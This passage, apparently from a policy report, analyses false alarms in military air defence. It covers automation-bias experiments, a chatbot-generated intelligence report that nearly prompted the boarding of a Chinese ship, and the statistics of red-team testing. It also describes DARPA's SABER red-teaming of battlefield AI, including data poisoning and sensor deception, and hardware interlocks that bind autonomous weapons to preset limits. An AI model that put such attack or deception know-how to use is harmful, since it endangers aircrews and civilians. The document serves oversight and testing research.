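In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) compared how people respond to advice from an AI program and from a human analyst. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, each person identified ten aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds to look at each. In most rounds, the program or analyst then offered an opinion, right or wrong at random, and the person could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

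People followed advice from a human more often than advice from an AI when both had been tested, but followed the AI more often when neither had. Those least familiar with AI changed their answers after its advice 19% of the time, compared with 29% for people with moderate familiarity and 22% for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI but not enough to recognise its limits.

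The curve is weaker evidence about false alarms than it looks, because it counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. The average participant also identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, when guessing would give 2.5, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. A more useful result is that among people who had done badly in practice and had little AI background, only about half of the changes made on an AI's advice were corrections. Among those who had done badly but had the most AI background, nearly 70% were.

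In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey, all aged 25 or under with some university education. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the question, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%. These figures allow for differences in age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and AI background.

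Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as tested as for one described as still in testing, and whether the adviser was human hardly mattered. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggest that military education, including courses on AI, may explain the cadets' better judgement, but say they cannot prove it. People were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the public took the survey in 2022, before chatbots became common. AI background also made no clear difference to the error once the analysis separated cadets from the public, which does not fit well with the idea that knowing about AI protects people.

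The cadets were also much better at identifying aircraft, getting 77% right in practice against 52% for the public. If both groups misread aircraft as often in the real rounds as in practice, then out of 100 wrong recommendations the cadets would misread 23 of the aircraft themselves, defer to the machine on another 8, and reject 69. The public would misread 48, defer on 18, and reject 34. This estimate is rough because the practice rounds had no time limit, but it suggests that the cadets accepted more wrong recommendations because they misread the aircraft than because they deferred to the machine. A clearer view of the aircraft might have helped them more than a warning about automation bias.

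The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. The 45% needs caution, because it probably includes many people who kept a right answer that the AI agreed with. It is meant to cover only trials where the AI contradicted the person's first answer, and the paper reports 516 such trials for the cadets. But 236 cadets with five easy rounds each, and AI advice in 44% of them, would have had about 519 rounds with AI advice of any kind. Only around half of those should have been disagreements, because the advice was random.

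Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite the Vincennes as a real case of people rejecting correct advice, saying that its Aegis system had identified Iran Air 655 as an airliner. The Navy's inquiry does not support this, since the track was labelled "unknown assumed enemy".

### Advice about whose lives to risk

A machine may also influence how much risk a person accepts when approving a shot. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 American military cadets who had worked for three months with an adviser in a realistic command-post simulation. The adviser was a robot for 41 of them and a human for the other 21. The cadets then chose, on a five-point scale, between saving soldiers and saving civilians in an imaginary war.

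When the adviser recommended the choice with the fewest deaths overall, which meant sacrificing civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human one. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answer again. About half of the 30 ended with their original answer.

The study had no control group that reconsidered without advice, so some of the movement may have had nothing to do with the adviser. It also did not involve identifying targets. But it matters for political authorisation because, if a leader sets the balance between missed threats and false positives and a machine then advises the officer on duty about it, the officer may move away from the leader's choice.

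### The false report about a Chinese ship

The participants in most of these experiments knew when advice came from a machine. But in the case that Keating contrasted with Petrov's, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship during the war with Iran while relying on what looked like an ordinary intelligence report about nuclear weapons parts on board. The intelligence report had gone out across the US military that spring. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

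According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, the information about the ship's cargo list came from US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii. A special operations analyst used a chatbot to examine it. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Military officials trust that format, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026).

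Officials, whom the accounts do not name, caught the mistake as armed troops were preparing to board. They looked more closely at the report, found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong, and called off the boarding. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the report "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or the government's own.

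People stopped this false alarm, which is evidence that human review can work. But the analyst, the first person who could have checked the chatbot, passed its error on. The people who caught it examined how the report had been produced, which was not obvious from the finished document. A label saying that AI had identified the cargo might have prompted that check earlier. Officials told CNN that the government has no single standard for checking AI output. An air-defence crew would have much less time for such a check.

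### From simulated tasks to missile crews

The experiments probably overstate how well a crew would reject a machine's errors. In the target tests, participants gave their own answer before they heard the machine's, whereas a Patriot operator sees the machine's label first and may never form a separate opinion. The advisers in these tests were also wrong about half the time, while a real system identifies most aircraft correctly. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with ones whose accuracy varied. A crew that has watched a reliable system through months of quiet shifts, as Hawley described, may be less ready to doubt it than a student working with a robot for the first time.

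Other features put the participants at a disadvantage. They could not ask for more evidence, while an officer with two minutes can call air traffic control or another radar. They worked alone, without colleagues who might object, although on the Gettysburg the colleagues shared the captain's false belief. Most had little or no training for the task. They were also in no danger. People playing a drone operator were reluctant to give up the answer "civilian", but a crew that expects a missile to hit its ship has a strong reason to lean towards treating a target as hostile.

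The 8% and the 67% are not reliable estimates for a real battery, because it is hard to tell which of these differences matters more. The experiments are better evidence that people generally defer to the machine most when they are unsure and contribute most when they have information it lacks.

### What might make people better at rejecting false alarms

Holbrook and colleagues recommend interfaces that make people think before they see a machine's advice, for example by requiring a pause or showing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which measures of this kind reduced excessive trust in AI among people planning healthy meals. Holbrook and colleagues did not test these measures on decisions about targets. Their own participants had already given an answer before the robot spoke, and still changed it in most disagreements. Asking operators for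 their own answer first may help, but it did not protect people who were unsure of what they had seen.

Telling operators how reliable the machine is seems more promising. The cadets took more notice of an adviser described as tested. In the experiment, heeding that adviser more could not improve their accuracy, because it was wrong as often as the other. On a real system, the description could be true and specific to the situation. A warning about known faults might have helped the crew of the Gettysburg and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

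The evidence for training is more indirect. The West Point results and the good results Hawley reported from coaching Patriot crews both fit the idea that training helps. But neither study assigned people to training at random and compared how many false alarms they rejected. An army could run that trial by giving a random half of its crews practice against planted false alarms, then testing all of them on new ones. Because a crew can reject every false alarm by never firing, the army would also have to count the real attacks each group wrongly rejected.

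## Testing air defence for false alarms

Testers can use planted false alarms to measure the effect of training and, before a system enters service, to estimate how often the machine and its crew together would fire at something harmless. The estimate is useful only if somebody acts on it, and the Army failed to act on its exercise results on Patriot before 2003.

### What goes into the test

In a red-team test for false positives, most of what the crew sees should be airliners, returning fighters, helicopters, private planes and birds, with a few attacks mixed in. Friendly flights over Iraq in 2003 outnumbered missile attacks by more than 4,000 to one. If half the tracks in a test are attackers, the crew learns to expect an attack every few minutes and gets little practice at leaving aircraft alone.

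The red team then makes some of the harmless objects look dangerous. Past incidents supply plenty of ideas:

| What the testers plant | Real case | What a good crew does |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly jet with a dead transponder | Tornado, 2003 | Looks for other evidence before firing |
| A fault that hides friendly IFF replies from the ship | USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Notices the fault and stops treating silence as suspicious |
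| A radar ghost that two batteries report | F/A-18, 2003 | Asks whether the two reports are independent |
| A drifting balloon | El Paso, 2026 | Holds fire unless something else points to a threat |
| A broken link to headquarters | Tehran, 2020 | Follows the rule on firing without approval |
| A launcher that shows directions wrongly | Tehran, 2020 | Notices that known flights appear in the wrong place |

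Testers should also combine these faults, because real faults rarely occur alone. The crew that shot down the Tornado faced a silent transponder, missing communications equipment and overly broad missile criteria at once. The six faults in the table make 15 pairs and 20 sets of three, so a test cannot cover every combination many times.

The test should also include deliberate deception. An enemy might try to make harmless aircraft look hostile so that the defenders waste missiles or shoot down an airliner. Brookings recommended red teams for military AI mainly to anticipate hostile action of this sort. But ordinary faults and misunderstandings explain most of the shootings described so far, so a red team that only played an enemy would miss the more common danger. RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems* also found that it is hard to distinguish an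 AI system's normal malfunctions from a deliberate attack. Testers should therefore give a crew credit for noticing that its picture of the airspace is unreliable, even if it cannot tell why.

### Scoring the crew and the machine together

The main score is the share of harmless objects that the system and crew engaged, out of all those they examined. Testers also need to count the real attacks missed, and record how many seconds the crew had left when the machine labelled the object and whether anyone looked for outside evidence.

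Testing the software and the crew separately and multiplying the results can understate wrongful engagements, because the tracks that fool the software are often the ones that would fool a person, such as a silent aircraft heading for the base. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software wrongly marks 20 of 10,000 harmless tracks as hostile. In a separate exercise, testers place wrong labels on tracks at random, and the crew approves 5% of them. Multiplying the two gives one wrongful engagement (20 × 0.05). If the crew would approve a quarter of the tracks that the software itself mislabels, there would be five.

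Testing the machine alone would also have missed the error on the Vincennes, where the crew misreported correct data. Only a test with real operators at real consoles could have shown how easily that could happen.

### Why it takes 30,000 clean trials

Suppose a system and its crew wrongly engage a harmless object with probability *p* in each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

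(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the left side is close to *e*⁻ⁿᵖ. Taking logarithms gives *np* ≈ 3.0, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*. A clean run of 300 trials shows only that the error rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials, and more if anything goes wrong:

| Wrongful engagements in the test | Upper bound on the error rate | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
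|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 63,000 |

The test can also reject good systems. A system with a true error rate of 1 in 20,000, twice as good as required, would complete 30,000 trials without a mistake only about 22% of the time. Even a system ten times better than required would fail about a quarter of the time. A buyer who wants to avoid rejecting good systems has to pay for a longer test that allows a few mistakes.

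A standard of 1 in 10,000 is not especially strict either. At that rate per sortie, Patriot would have shot down about four friendly aircraft in Iraq instead of two. Showing that a new system does better than Patriot's rate of 1 in 20,500 sorties would take more than 61,000 trials without an error.

All of this assumes that the trials are independent and representative. If testers record 300 flights and replay each one 100 times with small changes, they have 30,000 runs but perhaps little more information than the original 300 flights gave, because a system that handles a flight correctly once will probably do so again. A change to the software can also make old results irrelevant, because the new version may make mistakes that the old one did not.

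Testers can save a lot of work by concentrating on rare, difficult conditions. Suppose that one friendly flight in 1,000 has a dead transponder, and that the crew makes no mistakes in 300 trials with dead transponders. The crew's error rate in that condition is probably below 1%, so dead transponders should cause fewer than one wrongful engagement in 100,000 flights (0.01 × 0.001). Getting the same assurance from ordinary traffic would take 300,000 trials.

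But this calculation requires knowing how common the condition will be. If a fault on the ship hides half of all friendly replies, as a severe version of the Gettysburg's fault might, the same 300 trials guarantee only a rate below 1 in 200. The calculation also leaves out conditions that nobody thought of.

### What simulation can add

Running 30,000 live trials is impractical. At ten minutes each with a real aircraft, they would take 5,000 hours, or almost seven months of flying day and night. Software can process simulated tracks far faster. Crews are slower, but simulators make it possible to test them too. If each crew sees 20 harmless tracks an hour, 30 crews would get through 30,000 tracks in 50 hours each.

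Simulators also let testers safely try dangerous combinations, such as an airliner crossing a missile's path. Testers can repeat a situation while changing only one thing, such as the wording of an alert, to see whether the crew behaves differently.

However, 30,000 clean simulated trials only give an upper limit for the error rate in the simulator. They provide little evidence about faults that its programmers left out. A simulation in which radars never interfered with one another would not have produced the ghost missile that probably led to Nathan White's death, and one with perfect IFF equipment would not have shown what happened on the Gettysburg. Live trials are needed to find out which faults to simulate and to check that the simulated faults look like real ones to the crew.

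Recorded radar data is a useful compromise because it contains real birds, weather and interference. But a recorded aircraft cannot answer a radio call or turn away after a warning. Testers could also run a system on live traffic with its launchers disconnected. At 1,000 airliners a day, it would track 30,000 in a month, though many would be the same scheduled flights on the same routes, and few would resemble damaged jets returning from a battle. None of these methods reproduces the fear of a crew that thinks a missile is about to hit it.

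### SABER and attacks on battlefield AI

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, runs the best-documented American effort to build a red team for battlefield AI. DARPA's *SABER* describes the programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness, which aims to develop a model red team and a testing process that the armed forces can keep using. Researchers have known since 2014 that they can manipulate an AI system by controlling its input, but have mostly shown this in simulations or tidy physical settings. According to DARPA, the security risks on a real battlefield "remain largely unknown".

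Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages SABER, told SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too much on the AI model. An attacker can also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors or the data links. Faults outside the model can cause false alarms too. Even with perfect classification software, the misaligned launcher near Tehran could still have shown an airliner coming from the wrong direction.

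Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, set out two exercises of nine months each. In the first, the red team tries to slow down a ground vehicle that drives itself. In the second, it tries to make an autonomous drone fail its mission. Each exercise has four experiments, after one, three, six and nine months, and scores the red team by:

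*R* = 1 ÷ (*θ*ₚ*P* + *θ*ₜ*T* + *θ*꜀*C*)

Here *P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, *T* is the time the red team needed and *C* is the cost, both on a standard scale. The *θ* weights set how much each counts and add up to one. A higher *R* means a more effective red team. Suppose the weights are equal, *T* and *C* are both 0.5, and an attack halves the vehicle's speed. Then *P* is 0.5 and *R* is 2. If a better attack cuts the speed to a fifth of normal, *R* rises to 2.5, an improvement of 25%. The plan calls for improvements of 10%, 20% and 40% over the first experiment.

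Including time and cost is sensible, because an attack that takes a laboratory a year is less worrying than one that takes an afternoon. But neither exercise tests an air-defence system or counts harmless objects mistaken for threats. Adapting the score would mean replacing speed with the share of harmless tracks that the system engages, and adding a crew to the test.

SABER is also at an early stage. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February, and Kitware (2026), a software company, announced one for $4 million in May. Kitware's contract runs for two years and includes field tests, so complete results are unlikely before 2028.

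### Trials of drone detectors

Drone detectors are easier to test than missile defences because drones are cheap and a false alarm need not lead to a shot. The FAA tried several detectors at American airports in 2016 and 2017. It found that crowded radio frequencies made drones hard to detect, and that separating real drones from false positives took a lot of staff. A buyer also needs a false-alarm rate and has to know what it measures, because one false alarm per 1,000 birds could mean one a month in a desert and several a day beside a lake.

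Even a false-alarm rate that sounds low can produce far more false alarms than real ones. A US military spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that 230 drone incursions were reported over American bases in the year to September 2024, and about 420 in the following year. If 100 bases each had a detector that raised one false alarm a day, they would produce 36,500 false alarms a year. Even if all 420 reports were real drones and the detectors caught every one, about 99% of the alarms would be false. Some of the 420 reports may have been birds, stars or airliners, and part of the increase could come from people watching the sky more carefully.

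Results from actual use also lack the data needed to judge false positives. Military officials said in September 2026 that a laser on the Mexican border had brought down 11 drones in less than two weeks, while drone activity there fell by 75%, according to CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon*. If those figures are right, the laser may well have deterred smugglers, but they don't show how many balloons, birds and friendly drones its crews examined, or how many of those they fired at.

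The Pentagon's counter-drone task force, Joint Interagency Task Force 401, adopted standard testing guidelines in March 2026, according to ExecutiveGov. It also aims to create an authoritative data set for testing, according to the U.S. Army's *Pentagon leaders host interagency meeting to strengthen US counter-drone cooperation*. A shared set of harmless objects would let buyers compare detectors fairly, as long as manufacturers could not tune their products to it in advance.

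### Fewer people in the Pentagon's test office

The Pentagon's office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, independently assesses whether new weapons work. The armed services run most tests, while the office sets policy, oversees the major programmes and reports to Congress. Bastian named the office's staff among SABER's partners.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that Hegseth said a review had found redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The order cut the office's staff of 94 by about half. It cut the number of authorised civilian posts, many of them vacant, by 76%,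 from 126 to 30.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the effects in June 2026, as reported in Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staffing had recovered to 45 positions by September 2025, but the number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or ended. The office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route for new weapons. Staff told the GAO that they lacked expertise in electronic warfare, which a red team would need to test jamming and deception.

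The GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but it did not identify a case where this had happened. Looking for one became harder for outsiders in 2026, when the Pentagon took its public weapons testing reports offline, including old ones, and began requiring a Defense Department access card to read them. According to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), the official reason is that foreign adversaries could use AI to assemble a profile of American weaknesses. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross replied that public reports help ensure the military fixes dangerous faults.

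The official reason for secrecy has some merit, because an enemy would like to know exactly what makes a system mistake an airliner for a missile. But the Pentagon could publish how many harmless tracks a system examined and how many of them it engaged without revealing what caused its mistakes. The public would need those two numbers to judge a claim that a system is safe.

### Certification before the contract

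In its April 2026 paper *Hands on the Trigger*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that much of this scrutiny happen earlier. It asked Congress to require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract for a military AI system. The developer would have to show that the system met standards for privacy, robustness, human oversight, verification and explainability.

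The results would go into a compulsory "model card". The card would list the training data and its gaps, the conditions in which testers had validated the system, the conditions in which it was expected to perform worse, its known failures, and the uses for which it was not certified. An air-defence card might state that nobody had tested the system near a civilian airport or with the IFF equipment switched off.

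ARI's main reason is that crews cannot make up for design faults. Once a system is in service, its training data and operating limits are largely fixed, and commanders and contractors have come to depend on it. Patriot's waterfall development process, which left most testing until late, is a good example of how expensive this can become.

ARI also argues that modern AI needs more testing than older automation. People wrote the rules that Patriot and Aegis followed, so an engineer could in principle read the missile criteria and see that a descending Tornado met them. A neural network learns its rules from examples, and nobody can simply read them. It may also fail in a new place without warning. ARI's example is Maven, a Pentagon system that finds objects in images. It was trained mainly on data from the Middle East and was of little use in Ukraine until its developers added images from there.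 An air-defence classifier trained over a desert might have similar trouble with the birds and air traffic of a coastal city.

The former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the US government, takes a similar view in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*. He wants statistical scores for each type of mission instead of one general approval. He notes that Directive 3000.09 already requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons, so the disagreement is partly about when to test and who sees the results.

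The proposal has two weaknesses as a protection against false positives. First, it sets no maximum rate of wrongful engagements and no number of trials, so a developer could fill in every line of the card after a few hundred runs. Second, a certificate issued before the contract can cover only what exists by then. For a new interceptor system, the contract often pays for the prototype, and the crews who will operate it have not started training. A second certificate before the system enters service would solve the second problem but would take more time.

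ARI would also require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon kills, but it exempts defensive systems that must respond faster. For a close-in gun on a ship, certification would therefore matter more than the five-second rule.

### The memo that counts delay as a risk

Hegseth moved in the other direction on 28 September 2026, with a memo on weapons against drones. It tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using such a weapon. Approval is easier in several ways, as ExecutiveGov and The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a reprint of the Pentagon's press release, explain:

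- A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use case unless a material change creates a new risk.
- Officials should use test results and approvals from other services and agencies.
- They should grant interim approval if tests point to a low or manageable risk.
- Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the information they need.
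- An official who refuses a request must explain why in writing to Task Force 401. If nobody answers within 30 days, the applicant must notify Hegseth's office.

A corrected version of the memo in November kept this approach. It tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). The memo does not apply to Patriot or Golden Dome, and it does not change the rules on when troops may fire at a drone.

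The argument for moving quickly rests on the growing number of drones over American bases. In January, the DoD Office of Inspector General sent senior officials an advisory, *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026). Matt Ross, the director of Task Force 401, said that people often talk about the risk of action, but that he wanted to think about "the risk of inaction" (U.S. Army, *JIATF-401 marks 100 days of counter-drone operations*). Hegseth wrote that the Department would remove barriers so that warfighters could take down drones (quoted in Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

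The concern about missed threats is fair, because a base that waits a year for a weapon is undefended for that year, and traditional reviews rarely take that into account. Sharing results could also improve the statistics. If three services each run 10,000 independent, error-free trials of the same system and pool them, the upper bound on its error rate falls from 3 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. The memo assigns Task Force 401 to keep such data. Mistakenly bringing down a hobbyist's drone with a jammer is much less serious than launching a Patriot at an airliner, so it makes sense to require less proof for the jammer.

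The danger is that officials may count very different sites as the same use case. A safety review mostly checks whether a weapon might hurt its crew or bystanders, and a second one at the same site may add little. False alarms depend much more on location. Good performance on an empty desert range does not show that a laser system can tell party balloons from threats beside a city airport. The memo allows a new review if officials treat the move to a city as a material change. Otherwise, the desert result could be applied to every base in the country.

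The memo also puts pressure mainly on officials who refuse, because they have to sign an explanation and may have to defend it to more senior people. The published terms include no similar duty for officials who approve. "Low or manageable risk" also has no numerical threshold. After 300 clean trials, the true rate of wrongful engagements could still be close to 1%, which one official might call manageable and another might not.

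The El Paso case shows why critics worry about speed. Before the border agency used the laser, defence officials had wanted to hurry the talks on its safety, according to The Independent's *How a party balloon sparked a feud between the FAA and Pentagon*. Ding (2026), in *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico*, reported that the two agreed in March to test lasers together there, after the weapons had twice led to airspace closures in Texas.

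*Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (Vincent, 2026) describes a wider agreement that followed in November. The FAA will assess the safety of proposed counter-drone systems, recommend ways to reduce the danger, and restrict airspace if it thinks more protection is necessary. Hegseth said the border deployment had already shown that lasers could operate safely alongside civil aviation. The agencies have not published the agreement, and the FAA's powers described in their press release do not include a veto. The FAA's review should help protect aircraft near the target, but its stated purpose does not include checking whether the target is really a drone.

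Certification is partly compatible with the memo, because a thorough model card would be the kind of earlier evidence that the memo tells officials to reuse. But reuse makes the quality of the first test more important, because any mistakes in it would be reused too.

### Whether testing has prevented any shootings

No public study appears to link red-team testing to fewer wrongful engagements in combat. Testing could plausibly reduce them because it finds faults, but the Patriot record shows that an army can find a fault and not fix it. Armies that test carefully may also train and supervise their crews better, so a lower rate of friendly fire would not prove that testing was the cause.

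Friendly aircraft are shot down so rarely that it is very hard to tell whether red-team testing reduces the risk. Suppose that systems without such testing shot down one friendly aircraft in 20,500 sorties, as Patriot did in 2003, and that testing halved the rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need roughly 940,000 sorties in each group, with about 46 aircraft shot down in the untested group and 23 in the tested one. Each group would need more than 20 times as many sorties as coalition aircraft flew in the first month of the Iraq war.

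Researchers could get an answer much sooner by counting friendly aircraft wrongly labelled as hostile, whether or not anyone fired. If mislabelling happened 100 times as often as a shooting, about 9,400 sorties in each group would be enough. Military computers already record many of these labels. Researchers would still have to show that fewer wrong labels led to fewer wrongful shots, which is less certain with a crew like that of the Vincennes, whose worst errors were not in the computer.

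## Proposals to set human authority before the machine acts

A test can show how often a system and its crew fire at harmless aircraft, but a commander still has to decide when to switch the system on. For a close-in gun that can fire six seconds after detecting a target, that may be the last decision anyone has time to think about. Several authors therefore propose that people decide beforehand what the machine may shoot at, where, and for how long. Their proposals differ mainly in who sets those limits and what stops the machine from exceeding them.

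### Weapons control status for machines

The simplest proposal, made in the American Mind article *Machines Under Command*, is for commanders to govern autonomous weapons through weapons control status, an order they already use to govern air defence crews. The order stands until the commander changes it. No lock enforces it, and it works because the crew understands and obeys it.

A machine would need the same order expressed as measurements, so somebody has to specify which speeds, heights and signals count as hostile. The engineers who choose those numbers may then affect the outcome more than the commander who chooses the status. The British Tornado was lost in 2003 partly because Patriot's criteria were too broad.

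### Advance control directives

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes that a commander write an advance control directive, which records what a machine may do when events move too fast for a person to follow or when the machine is out of contact. The idea comes from the advance care directive in medicine, in which patients record which treatments they would refuse if they later became unable to decide.

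The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and experienced operators. They would run the machine through simulated missions, slowing down fast engagements until a person could follow each decision. Devitt lists nine kinds of content for the directive, including the missions the commander authorises, the conditions in which the system works, its weaknesses, the commander's tolerance for risk, who is responsible for each function, and the records the machine must keep. The commander who signs must know the system closely. More senior commanders need only a good summary, but they accept ultimate responsibility. The directive would cover a set period, and each country would decide the details.

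A directive signed in advance has the advantage of giving everyone the same wording. On 11 September 2001, the conditions for shooting down an airliner changed as officials passed along a spoken order.

Devitt acknowledges a wealth of evidence that advance care directives have little connection with the outcomes that matter. A patient's condition changes quickly near death, and earlier conversations rarely cover the situation that arises. Devitt replies that people can confine a machine to a few functions, which they cannot do with a patient. That is fair for a gun that only shoots down missiles. But in a hospital, a doctor or relative reads the directive at the bedside and may notice that it does not fit the case, a check that an automatic battery lacks. Devitt also assumes that the machine cannot depart from the directive, but describes no mechanism to prevent it.

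### Limits set in design, tasking and deployment

In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) objects to asking whether a human is in the loop at the moment of firing. Deveraux argues that a human is always in the loop somewhere, because people design the weapon, give it a task, and choose when and where to use it. In Deveraux's view, the Pentagon lacks a clear statement of what a commander must do before switching such a weapon on.

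Deveraux would require certified operators, a named level of command for each type of weapon, limits on each mission, and an investigation when something goes wrong. A division or joint task force might control weapons that search for targets deep in enemy territory, while a brigade or battalion could release less controversial ones. Before a mission, staff would complete a checklist covering where the weapon may fly and fire, which targets it may attack in each phase, and how long it may operate without human contact. A weapon that found no target within those limits could return to base or destroy itself.

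In the monograph's invented air defence mission, a swarm of small drones protects troops by flying into enemy drones and aircraft. The commander's order sets when the operator may activate the swarm and where it may attack. The operator watches the swarm on a tablet and can stop it, but if the unit comes under attack, the commander may release the operator from watching. This makes military sense because the operator may be needed in the fight, but it removes the last human check when friendly aircraft may be arriving to help. Deveraux admits that the drones might struggle to tell friend from foe, especially if the enemy uses electronic countermeasures.

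The monograph notes that defensive systems have killed friendly forces and civilians, but it treats Patriot's role as settled and not worth evaluating further. It therefore misses useful evidence about the framework. When a Patriot crew shot down the Tornado, most of what Deveraux asks for was present in some form, including trained operators, authority to fire and a later investigation, but the limits themselves were too loose to prevent the shootdown.

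Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* also divides control among designers, commanders and operators, and suggests that operators have in some ways the least. It is more cautious about commanders, who can restrict the area, targets and time but rarely know exactly how a system will perform or how its surroundings will change. Because no test can cover every possibility, commanders need to be told the conditions in which the system is likely to fail before they set those limits.

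### Lighter control for some defensive systems

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, doubt that decisions made beforehand are enough. They criticise a Dutch "wider loop" proposal, under which commanders exercise control when they plan an attack. This can work for fixed targets that planners already know about, but it works badly for targets that appear later. The state still has a duty to protect civilians then, even though it has given up its means of influencing events.

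Their report, written in 2019 for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, sets out five levels of control:

| Level | What the person does | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selects the target and starts the attack | Assists |
| 2 | Chooses from a list of targets | Suggests the list |
| 3 | Approves or refuses a target | Selects the target |
| 4 | Supervises and can stop the attack | Selects the target and attacks |
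| 5 | Sets the goals beforehand | Does everything else |

Levels 1 and 2 would be the default for all weapons. Governments could agree exceptions by treaty, but Level 5 would never be acceptable. Each exception would be written as an "if-then" rule. The "if" part would describe the weapon's task, its surroundings and any features that make it hard to predict, such as an ability to learn. The "then" part would state the level of control.

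Amoroso and Tamburrini think level 4 could suit systems that defend sites or vehicles with people in them. Their examples are Phalanx, the German MANTIS gun and Israel's Iron Dome, when used against incoming shells and missiles. States would therefore authorise the type of control, and a military operator would supervise the system while it was on and stop a mistaken attack by vetoing it.

The exception is most useful when a defence must respond quickly, but that is also when an operator has the least time to use the veto. In a footnote, Amoroso and Tamburrini concede that some defensive responses may be too fast for any human to follow. They suggest special rules for these, with a display that colours each incoming object by how closely it resembles a known projectile. The display could help an operator spot a doubtful target, but only if there were time to look at it. An exception limited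 to missiles also protects aircraft only if the machine can tell the two apart, and Patriot twice mistook aircraft for missiles in 2003.

### Limits that the hardware enforces

The Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) goes furthest towards binding the machine to limits set in advance. Blycha, Myint and colleagues, who propose it in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), designed it mainly for AI agents that do business for companies, but also apply it to military systems.

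A planner writes the mission plan as an ordinary military order and pairs its paragraphs with rules that a computer can check. The rules can fix the area, the period and the classes of target. An officer approves the plan, which brings it into force and records the officer as the person who set its scope. A checking device, which the paper calls a "legal interlock", then compares each proposed act with the rules before the machine acts, and can allow it, refuse it or refer it to a person. On a physical system, a dedicated chip applies the most urgent rules even when communications are down.

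If the link fails, the machine's authority ends at the limits set in the plan. A commander can also cancel the authority early, but the cancellation takes effect only when it reaches the machine. The chip then stops the machine from acting under the plan.

Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that the rules the chip enforces do not constrain the machine on any point the drafters left out. AULA can also refuse sensor data if it cannot verify where the data came from or whether someone has altered them. This would help against a forged radar track, but not against an accidental error. The misaligned launcher near Tehran had incorrect data, but they would have passed this check because they came unaltered from the right radar.

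### A code from outside the battery

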